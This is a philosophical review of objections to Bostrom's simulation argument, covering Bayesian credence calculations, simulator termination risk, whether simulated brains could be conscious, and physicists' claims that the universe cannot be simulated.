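Jonathan Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, thinks Bostrom trusts our evidence in one place and discards it in another. To argue that posthumans could run huge numbers of simulations, Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computation. But to apply the indifference principle, he also needs us to have no evidence about whether we are simulated, and so none that we have physical human hands. Surely we know at least as much about our hands as about far-future computers.

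A similar objection is that if we are simulated, we can't trust the observations on which Bostrom's argument rests. Bostrom replies that his conclusion follows either way. If we are in a simulation, he says, then simulations are possible and (3) is true. If we aren't, then our evidence about computing is reliable, and the original reasoning shows that (1), (2) or (3) is probably true.

The first half of this reply overlooks the possibility that we are simulated by beings who can run only a handful of simulations. Most people like us would then be unsimulated, and (3) would be false. Birch therefore thinks the reply supports only a four-way conclusion: we are simulated, or (1), (2) or (3) is true. That is still interesting, but it no longer determines how confident you should be that you are simulated. He adapts the DNA example to show why. Suppose you hear that 60 per cent of people carry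 the sequence, but also that only non-carriers can rely on the figure they hear. If you are a carrier, the real figure might be 1 per cent or 99 per cent. It's hard to say how confident you should be that you carry the sequence, and your credence need not be at least 60 per cent.

Birch argues that a simulated person couldn't infer from the computers they see that the simulators' machines are at least as powerful, because simulators could fake the appearance of a powerful computer by giving one observer the right experiences. He allows an exception, based on work by the philosopher Adam Elga, if you know that a simulated person has exactly your experiences. You could then be unsure which of the two you are and still trust your physics, because you would both hold the same beliefs about the same world. Birch thinks posthumans are very unlikely to produce such exact duplicates. A looser match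 would be enough if simulated people generally had an accurate picture of physics, but he sees no reason to expect this.

There is some reason to think that ancestor-simulations would stay close to the real laws of nature. Preston Greene points out in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018) that researchers who simulate history to find out what would have happened under other conditions would spoil their results by departing far from those laws. This doesn't apply to simulations run for other purposes, but Bostrom's argument is about ancestor-simulations. Greene also replies to Birch that hands made of bits would still be real hands. This reply seems less effective, because Birch could ask instead whether we know that our hands are made of cells and not code.

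### Squids and bookshelves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops Birch's worry through a series of cases. In one, you wake in a white room with a 3 on your hand. According to a sign, ten people are in such rooms, nine of them are simulated, and each has a number drawn at random from a hat. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90 per cent confident that you are simulated. But if you also read on the sign that the nine simulated people are squid-people with tentacles and the unsimulated one is human, you can tell from your arms that you aren't simulated.

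Carlsmith thinks that our own situation, as the usual version of the argument presents it, is more like the squid case. In that version, we accept our ordinary picture of the world but can't tell where in it we are. But we build the picture outwards from what we see. Carlsmith starts with the particular books on his shelf, then adds his room, the Earth and its future, which may include an enormous number of ancestor-simulations. The simulators won't know exactly which books he owned, so he can assume that nobody in the simulations will see that shelf. Only one person in the picture sees those books, and that person is unsimulated, so Carlsmith can tell which person he is.

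Carlsmith doesn't recommend this as a way of proving that you aren't simulated. Imagine a scientist who is about to press a button that creates nine simulated people with exactly her experiences, each facing what looks like the same button. She should suspect that she is one of the nine. Now suppose the scanner can't copy the random speckles of light in her visual field. It would be silly for her to drop her suspicion for that reason, and speckles seem no different in principle from books. He concludes that the inference may be sound but that the usual account of why it works is wrong.

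His second version begins before you have seen anything. Suppose there is one original Earth and there are nine imperfect simulations of it, and that a certain bookshelf appears in exactly one of the ten places. Nothing about the books makes the original a likelier place than any of the simulations, so you should give the ten possible arrangements equal prior probability. When you later see the shelf, you can't rule out any of them, because it exists in all ten. Your credence that you are on the original Earth should therefore be 10 per cent. More generally, with $N$ simulations, and with your observations $r$ times less likely to turn up in any particular simulation than in the original,

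$$\frac{Cr(\text{simulated})}{Cr(\text{original})} = \frac{N}{r}$$

If there are a thousand simulations, and each is ten times less likely than the original to contain your observations, the odds are still 100 to 1 that you are simulated.

This partly answers Birch, because it explains why you might keep your general picture of the world while doubting your place in it. It also has the strange consequence that you couldn't rule out being simulated even if humanity were certain to simulate only squids. You would have to compare that world with similar ones in which some other animal simulates humans and misleads them into expecting to simulate squids.

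Carlsmith remains wary for two reasons. First, it's often unclear which worlds count as similar. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's sides are shorter than six inches is a half if you spread your credence evenly over lengths, a quarter if you spread it over face areas, and an eighth if you spread it over volumes. Second, large numbers of simulations can outweigh any evidence. Even if all our scientific evidence indicated that simulations needed far too much computing power to be practical, and that an asteroid was about to kill us anyway, there might still be a civilisation somewhere running a vast number of simulations of worlds that look just like that. Unless you thought this extremely improbable, you would conclude by the same reasoning that you were in one of them. Bostrom's evidence about computing would then be irrelevant, since you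 would reach the same conclusion without it. You can avoid this by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of people, but Carlsmith suspects that this only hides the problem.

### Would self-preservation stop the simulators?

The philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument leaves more ways to avoid concluding that we are simulated. It holds that either there is a *sim blocker*, meaning anything that keeps simulated people like us from outnumbering unsimulated ones, or we are probably simulated. Blockers include the impossibility of conscious simulations, the resources they would need, early extinction and lack of interest. Chalmers puts the probability that we are simulated at roughly 25 per cent. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (not Sam Harris) cites this figure and argues that it is premature to think the probability so high, because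 there is good reason to expect fear to act as a blocker.

His argument builds on Greene's, which starts from a risk Bostrom had noted, that simulators might end a simulation whose inhabitants begin to run their own. If the inhabitants of every simulation started many more, the simulations would eventually need more computing power than any finite computer in base reality could supply, and programmers today usually stop a runaway program. So a civilisation that runs its first ancestor-simulation may prompt its own simulators to shut it down.

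Greene illustrates the decision with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs it herself. Greene values running the program at 1 if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it at 0. Margaret should expect her copies to reason as she does. With a million copies, if she runs the program the odds are a million to one that she is a copy, so her expected value is about −0.999998. If she decides against it, the original Margaret presumably did too, so there are no copies and she can be fairly confident that she is the original. (Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about and not by what it indicates, gives her no stable answer. The surer she is that she will run the program, the surer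 she should be that doing so would kill her, and vice versa.)

Keith Harris argues that every posthuman civilisation would be in much the same position. Even if a civilisation has the resources to run its own simulations, the people in them may run more, until one more exceeds those resources. Simulators further down might also end a simulation early to protect themselves. He doesn't think our recklessness about nuclear weapons and the climate is a good guide to how posthuman civilisations would behave, because in those cases each country can gain by doing what harms everyone, whereas each would-be simulator has its own reason to hold back. He adds that a civilisation must have handled dangers fairly well to become posthuman at all.

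This is a good argument that many civilisations would hesitate, but (2) requires almost all of them to abstain. Bostrom replies that most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of posthuman civilisations valued simulations more than safety, or if some of their members ran simulations against the common interest. For example, if one civilisation in a thousand became posthuman, only one in ten million of those ran ancestor-simulations, and each of these ran a trillion, there would still be 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one.

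Greene anticipates the point about rogue individuals. If posthumans couldn't stop them from running simulations, he says, they presumably couldn't stop them from using nuclear weapons or malicious nanobots either, and then (1) would be true. But while a civilisation in base reality may well die if it fails to control its weapons, it comes to no harm if it fails to control its simulators, because nobody outside it can switch it off. Caution about simulations only reduces the number it runs, so the few reckless civilisations in base reality could produce nearly all the simulated people.

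Variety among civilisations makes it even harder for all of them to refrain from running simulations. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, point out that aliens might simulate beings like us, perhaps to estimate how often civilisations arise and so explain why they haven't met any. Keith Harris's argument therefore has to work for minds with very different values, including some that don't much mind dying. This doesn't refute him, because aliens could also fear being switched off.

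The argument also tends to undermine itself. If civilisations became convinced that everybody abstains, they would conclude that they were almost certainly in base reality and would have much less to fear. Some fear might remain, since even a very small risk of annihilation is a strong reason for caution, but it's hard to see how this could produce near-universal restraint. Self-preservation should raise our credence in (2) somewhat, but it doesn't make it highly probable.

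### Kipping's calculation

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, tried to put a number on the whole question. He combines (1) and (2) into one hypothesis, that nobody runs simulations with conscious inhabitants, and gives it a prior probability of one half. The other half goes to the hypothesis that somebody does. If there are $N_{sim}$ simulated realities and one base reality, then

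$$P(\text{base reality}) = \frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{N_{sim} + 1}$$

The probability that we are simulated is 45 per cent with nine simulations, and it approaches 50 per cent as the number grows but never reaches it. Kipping also takes into account that we haven't yet run any such simulations ourselves, but this changes little. If every reality that runs simulations runs ten, the probability is about 47 per cent.

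This is the same calculation that undercuts Musk's "one in billions", with one half as the credence that (1) or (2) is true. Bostrom never assumed that both are false, so it isn't an objection to his argument. The answer comes almost entirely from the prior, so we can't learn much from it about how likely we are to be simulated. If you gave (1), (2) and (3) a third each, as Bostrom once roughly did, the same method would put the probability that we are simulated at just under a third. Kipping notes that one might give the simulation hypothesis a lower prior because it is more complex.

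### If we ran an ancestor-simulation ourselves

Bostrom holds that running ancestor-simulations would give us strong evidence against (1) and (2), leaving (3). Kipping agrees that we would then almost certainly be simulated. Keith Harris thinks the evidence would be equivocal, because it would count against our being in a simulation whose makers prevent further ones but not against our being in one whose makers allow them. He thinks simulators would have good reason to prevent further simulations, so he is inclined to treat success as evidence that we are *not* simulated.

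Kipping's model can give either answer. If each reality that runs simulations runs $\lambda$ of them, then once we have run some ourselves,

$$P(\text{base reality}) = \frac{\lambda}{N_{sim}}$$

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1,000. If simulated people never run simulations, $N_{sim}$ is also 1,000, and the probability that we are in base reality is 1, because only the original civilisation would ever have run simulations, as we had just done. If a tenth of those 1,000 simulated realities run 1,000 simulations each, $N_{sim}$ is 101,000 and the probability falls to about 1 per cent. With more layers it falls much further, and Kipping gets his answer by assuming many layers.

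Bostrom has suggested that most simulated civilisations may never run genuine simulations, because their simulators would step in first. If so, his conclusion holds much better just before we start a simulation of our own than afterwards. Suppose that for every original civilisation about to start one, 1,000 simulated civilisations are about to do the same, and that the simulators stop 999 of those. Just before we started ours, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 that we were simulated, but if it worked and we were still here, the odds would be even.

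## Whether people and worlds like ours can be simulated

An ancestor-simulation is possible only if a computer program can have experiences and somebody can get enough computing power to run it. Most critics of Bostrom's reasoning grant both points for the sake of argument. Others deny one of them, and a few physicists say they have shown that our universe can't be a simulation.

### Could a simulated brain be conscious?

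One objection to simulated consciousness is that we have no reason to expect a simulated brain to have experiences, since a simulated stomach doesn't digest food and simulated water doesn't make the computer wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reject this objection but admit that it sounds like common sense. It is most convincing if consciousness depends on something that living bodies do and programs only describe.

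Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) defend a view of this kind in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper. They call substrate-independence a debatable metaphysical hypothesis, and stress that nobody has explained why any arrangement of matter or code should give rise to experience. They propose instead that experience is fundamental and doesn't have to emerge from anything, but that only a living body that actively maintains itself can be a conscious subject. They conclude that it is permissible to unplug a machine that begs for its life. If they are right, the fact that you are conscious proves that you aren't a program.

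Their argument depends partly on what they mean by "conscious". They distinguish what an experience feels like from the underlying process of being alive, which continues in dreamless sleep, and they use "consciousness" only for that process. If a machine had only the feeling, they say, its experience would be so unlike ours that we'd need another word for it. But the simulation argument is about what experiences feel like. If a simulated person could see red and feel pain just as you do, you couldn't use your own experiences to rule out being simulated, whatever we called those experiences.

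Integrated information theory provides a more precise objection. It holds that consciousness depends on the causal powers of a system's physical parts, so running the right program isn't enough. Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that, if the theory is true, an ordinary stored-program computer could reproduce another system's functions perfectly without reproducing its consciousness. That would seriously weaken Bostrom's argument, because even a flawless simulation of every synapse might not be conscious. But the theory is highly controversial.

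Kanai and Ma defend a computational view of consciousness by considering what the machine physically does. A climate model simulates a storm only because people interpret its variables as pressure and temperature. A machine *implements* a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires, and would also do so for inputs it never receives. It *intrinsically realises* the computation if those states are also real causal divisions within the machine, rather than groupings an observer chose. If consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, anything that realises the same organisation is conscious in the same way, even if we call it a simulation, so anyone who disagrees has to identify what the machine lacks.

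This seems a good answer to the point about wet computers, but it doesn't establish substrate-independence, which the "if" more or less assumes. It may also mean that simulating people takes more computing power. Kanai and Ma don't think that matching a brain's inputs and outputs is enough, since a gigantic lookup table could do that. Simulators who used less computing power by replacing neurons with shortcuts might produce characters who behave convincingly but feel nothing.

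### What experts think

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. Of these, 18 worked on digital minds, 18 on AI research or policy, and 20 in philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields. Seven were professional forecasters, and four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a "digital mind" as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

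Participants gave a median probability of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100 per cent. Their median probability that anyone will ever create them was 73 per cent. The median was 4.5 per cent for creation by 2025, 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Participants expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems, but they thought brain simulations, the kind Bostrom's argument depends on, were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle.

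Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. One participant also noted that "possible" could mean either logically possible or allowed by the laws of nature, and Bostrom's argument requires the second. The 73 per cent figure is some guide to whether the laws of nature allow digital minds, but it is probably too low, because participants also allowed for catastrophes and for a decision not to create digital minds, which are close to possibilities (1) and (2). These experts' credence in the premise was therefore presumably between 73 and 90 per cent. If you would otherwise give (3) a probability of one third, doubts of that size should lower that to between 24 and 30 per cent.

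### What a simulated world would cost

Simulating brains may take fewer resources than simulating the physical world around them. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Vazza (2025) calculated the resources needed to simulate that world and concluded that nobody in a universe like ours could do it.

He starts from a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius $R$ containing energy $E$, the maximum number of bits is

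$$I_{max} = \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ takes at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza multiplies the two to get a minimum energy for encoding a complete description of the region. He sets $T$ at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is generous to the simulators because a warmer computer would need more energy.

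| What they simulate | Finest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, full resolution | $1.6 \times 10^{-33}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{124}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{108}$ |
| Earth, full resolution | $1.6 \times 10^{-33}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{74}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{59}$ |
| Earth, low resolution | $1.2 \times 10^{-21}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{51}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{35}$ |

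Simulating the whole universe would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ times the energy the visible universe contains. To simulate Earth at full resolution, the simulators would have to convert something like a star cluster into energy, then use about as much again for every step of the simulation. A low-resolution Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes.

Vazza rules out this last case because it would run too slowly. High-energy neutrinos pass through the Earth, and the most energetic ones detected have a wavelength of about $10^{-21}$ centimetres. He infers that the simulation must resolve that scale throughout the planet and advance in steps of about $4 \times 10^{-32}$ seconds. Even a black hole, which he treats as the fastest possible computer, would then take $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ seconds, or about 1.3 million years, to simulate one second. (Vazza gives 14 million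 years, apparently a slip in the conversion.) He also tries steps of $10^{-20}$ seconds, roughly the shortest interval measured directly. One simulated second then takes no more than a few hours, though the computer would still need an astronomical power supply.

So the amount of computation needed depends heavily on whether the simulation has to include the neutrino's journey. By Vazza's figures, simulating the low-resolution Earth takes about $4 \times 10^{82}$ bit operations per simulated second. Bostrom's highest estimate for the brain implies about $10^{27}$ operations per second for all eight billion people now alive. Simulating the planet therefore takes some $10^{55}$ times as many operations as simulating its inhabitants' minds.

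### Faking the physics

Bostrom replies that critics like Vazza "miss the point" because simulators only have to keep people from noticing anything odd, as he argued in 2003. They don't have to simulate a neutrino's path through the Earth's interior if they can give the detector a plausible reading. He also granted in 2003 that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level was "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. Even if complete simulations were possible, he says, simulators could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones with the same resources, so we would be unlikely to be in a complete one.

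This reply assumes that a program can work out what observers would see with far less computation than simulating the physics would take. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts this. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports her objection that Bostrom needs to explain what algorithm would identify conscious observers, anticipate what they will look at and fill in the details without any visible inconsistency. Climate scientists have to approximate small-scale processes rather than ignore them, because these processes affect large-scale weather. They know whether the approximations work only because they can check them against real observations.

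Bostrom replies that the simulators would have direct access to every simulated brain, so they could predict shifts of attention, and that a superintelligent AI could invent details as needed. He also points out that our brains produce dreams that convince us at the time. But dreamers don't usually compare measurements with many other people, as scientists do. Where people can check results independently, as Bostrom grants they can with computers, the simulators might have to do much of the real computation.

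Nobody knows how much computing power all this would take, but Bostrom's planet-sized computer would have far more than the brains alone need. If simulating the surroundings took a million billion times as much computing power as simulating the brains, the computer could still run today's world in roughly real time. But it could run only one such world, and Bostrom needs posthumans to run enormous numbers of them.

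Edge and Brown (2026) criticised Vazza in a commentary in the same journal. In a companion essay, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they complain that he dismisses the relevant version in one paragraph. In that paragraph, he says that giving several people a consistent shared world "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the Earth once they start doing experiments. They are right that he doesn't calculate this, but they don't calculate the resources needed to fake such a world consistently either. Vazza (2026) answered on Mastodon, "I stand by my take", adding that he had tested the versions that physics can test.

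### The claim of logical impossibility

Vazza leaves open the possibility of simulators whose physics is very different from ours. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, go further and conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible". They argue as follows:

1. A theory of quantum gravity, from which space and time would emerge, is a formal system. It consists of a language, a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems.
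2. The system has to be consistent and able to express arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, its language therefore contains true statements that it can't prove. (They also cite Tarski's theorem that such a system can't define its own truth, and Chaitin's that it can't decide statements above a certain complexity.)
3. Some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of a black hole.
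4. A complete theory must account for these facts too, so it needs an extra ingredient, a "truth predicate", which certifies statements as true without deriving them by any algorithm.
5. This enlarged, non-algorithmic theory is what produces our universe. A computer can run only the algorithmic part, so no computer could produce our universe.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, a comment from December 2025, Redden objects that a program doesn't have to prove every truth about itself to run. His example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. Yet a computer can easily work out each generation from the last. Redden says that showing a computer couldn't run our universe would require evidence that nature solves problems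 no ordinary computer can, and that we have none.

Faizal and colleagues don't appear to have replied. They could say that nature does contain something non-algorithmic, since they claim that their truth predicate is "actualized in nature". But their argument would then rest entirely on this claim, which Gödel's theorem doesn't support. The theorem guarantees that there are unprovable truths about numbers, and they simply assert that some of these correspond to facts about black holes. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) likewise treats Gödel's result as one about formal reasoning. Faizal and colleagues also cite proofs that certain questions in physics are undecidable, such as whether a quantum material has an energy gap above its lowest state. Those proofs rule out a single method that answers the question for every possible material, but a simulator only has to compute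 what happens next in one universe.

They also rely on an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human understanding goes beyond computation. This part of their paper could matter most to Bostrom's argument, because if human thought isn't computable, no program could reproduce our minds. But the claim is disputed, and the mathematics doesn't establish it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, rejects Penrose's speculations and adds that they aren't the main issue for the simulation hypothesis anyway. That seems right, because if physics did allow uncomputable processes, simulators might be able to build machines that used them. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) mentions this possibility when it discusses exotic spacetimes that might permit such machines.

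Bostrom does not assume, as Faizal and colleagues say he does, that an algorithm could generate every physical truth. His simulators leave out most of the physics, so they can leave out the undecidable parts too.

The press coverage mostly followed the university's announcement. UBC Okanagan's *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (2025) stated on 30 October that the researchers had "mathematically proven" the simulation to be impossible. Daily Hive's *No red pill* (2025), a local report from the same day, was a little more careful, writing that the study "claims" this. Later stories were less careful. In July 2026, LampLighter (2026), in *Scientists*, a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, quoted a *Computerworld* story in which the researchers had "determined this is not mathematically possible". In September, nine months after Redden's comment,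 Parolari (2026) wrote in *El universo no sigue ningún código*, for Gizmodo's Spanish edition, that mathematical logic had "just" shown the universe couldn't be a simulation.

### Earlier tests from physics

Something similar happened in 2017, when the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin studied a phenomenon related to the quantum Hall effect, which occurs when electrons confined to a thin layer meet a strong magnetic field. They found that the difficulty of simulating it by a standard method, quantum Monte Carlo, grows exponentially with the number of particles, so it soon exceeds what any ordinary computer can handle. Just listing the full quantum state of 300 particles with two possible states each takes about $10^{90}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Bostrom recalls that some media reported Ringel and Kovrizhin's result as proof that we aren't in a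 simulation.

This result is better grounded than Faizal and colleagues' but more limited. It concerns how much work a particular kind of calculation takes, whereas they claim that no amount of computation would be enough. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers or fake the readings of the few laboratories that study such systems.

Physicists have also looked for ways to detect a simulation. *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2014) argues that if our universe ran on a cubic grid of points in space and time, the highest-energy cosmic rays could arrive unevenly from different directions, in a pattern that reflected the grid. This pattern would be striking evidence of a simulation, but we would learn little from failing to find it. Bostrom notes that human physicists already have improved grid methods that remove such effects,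 and he thinks simulators would be unlikely to waste computing power on a uniform grid across the whole universe.

### What a successful disproof would do

If somebody proved that nobody can run ancestor-simulations, we could stop worrying about being simulated, but the proof would not refute Bostrom's argument. He concludes that at least one of three possibilities is true. In the abstract of his paper, possibility (2) is that any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its evolutionary history. If nobody can run them, (2) is true, so his conclusion still holds.

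It's different if we read (2) as it comes out of the formula, where it means that $f_I$, the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor-simulations, is close to zero. Posthumans might be very interested and simply unable to do it. Say that half of all civilisations become posthuman and half of those are interested, but that each interested civilisation runs no simulations, so that $N_I = 0$. Then

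$$f_{sim} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0}{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0 + 1} = 0$$

Here $f_P$ and $f_I$ are both one half and $f_{sim}$ is zero, so all three possibilities are false. The three-way conclusion fails because $N_I$ isn't large. It would also fail if simulations were possible but needed so many resources that each interested civilisation could run only four. The same fractions would then make $f_{sim}$ exactly one half, so all three possibilities would again be false, yet you should be 50 per cent confident that you are simulated.

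Which proposition is true also depends on definitions. Neukart and colleagues define a posthuman civilisation as one that can simulate conscious beings. On that definition, no civilisation could become posthuman if such simulations were impossible, so (1) would be true instead of (2). If computers could simulate human history but not consciousness, posthumans might run any number of simulations with no conscious people in them. On a literal reading of the abstract, (2) would then be false, but it would be true if an ancestor-simulation has to contain conscious people, as it does in Bostrom's argument.

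A disproof like Vazza's would apply only to simulators whose physics resembles ours. Even if it also ruled out simplified simulations, we could still be living in a computer in a universe with very different laws. But Bostrom's argument would then give us no reason to think so, because he estimates what posthumans could do from the physics we know.
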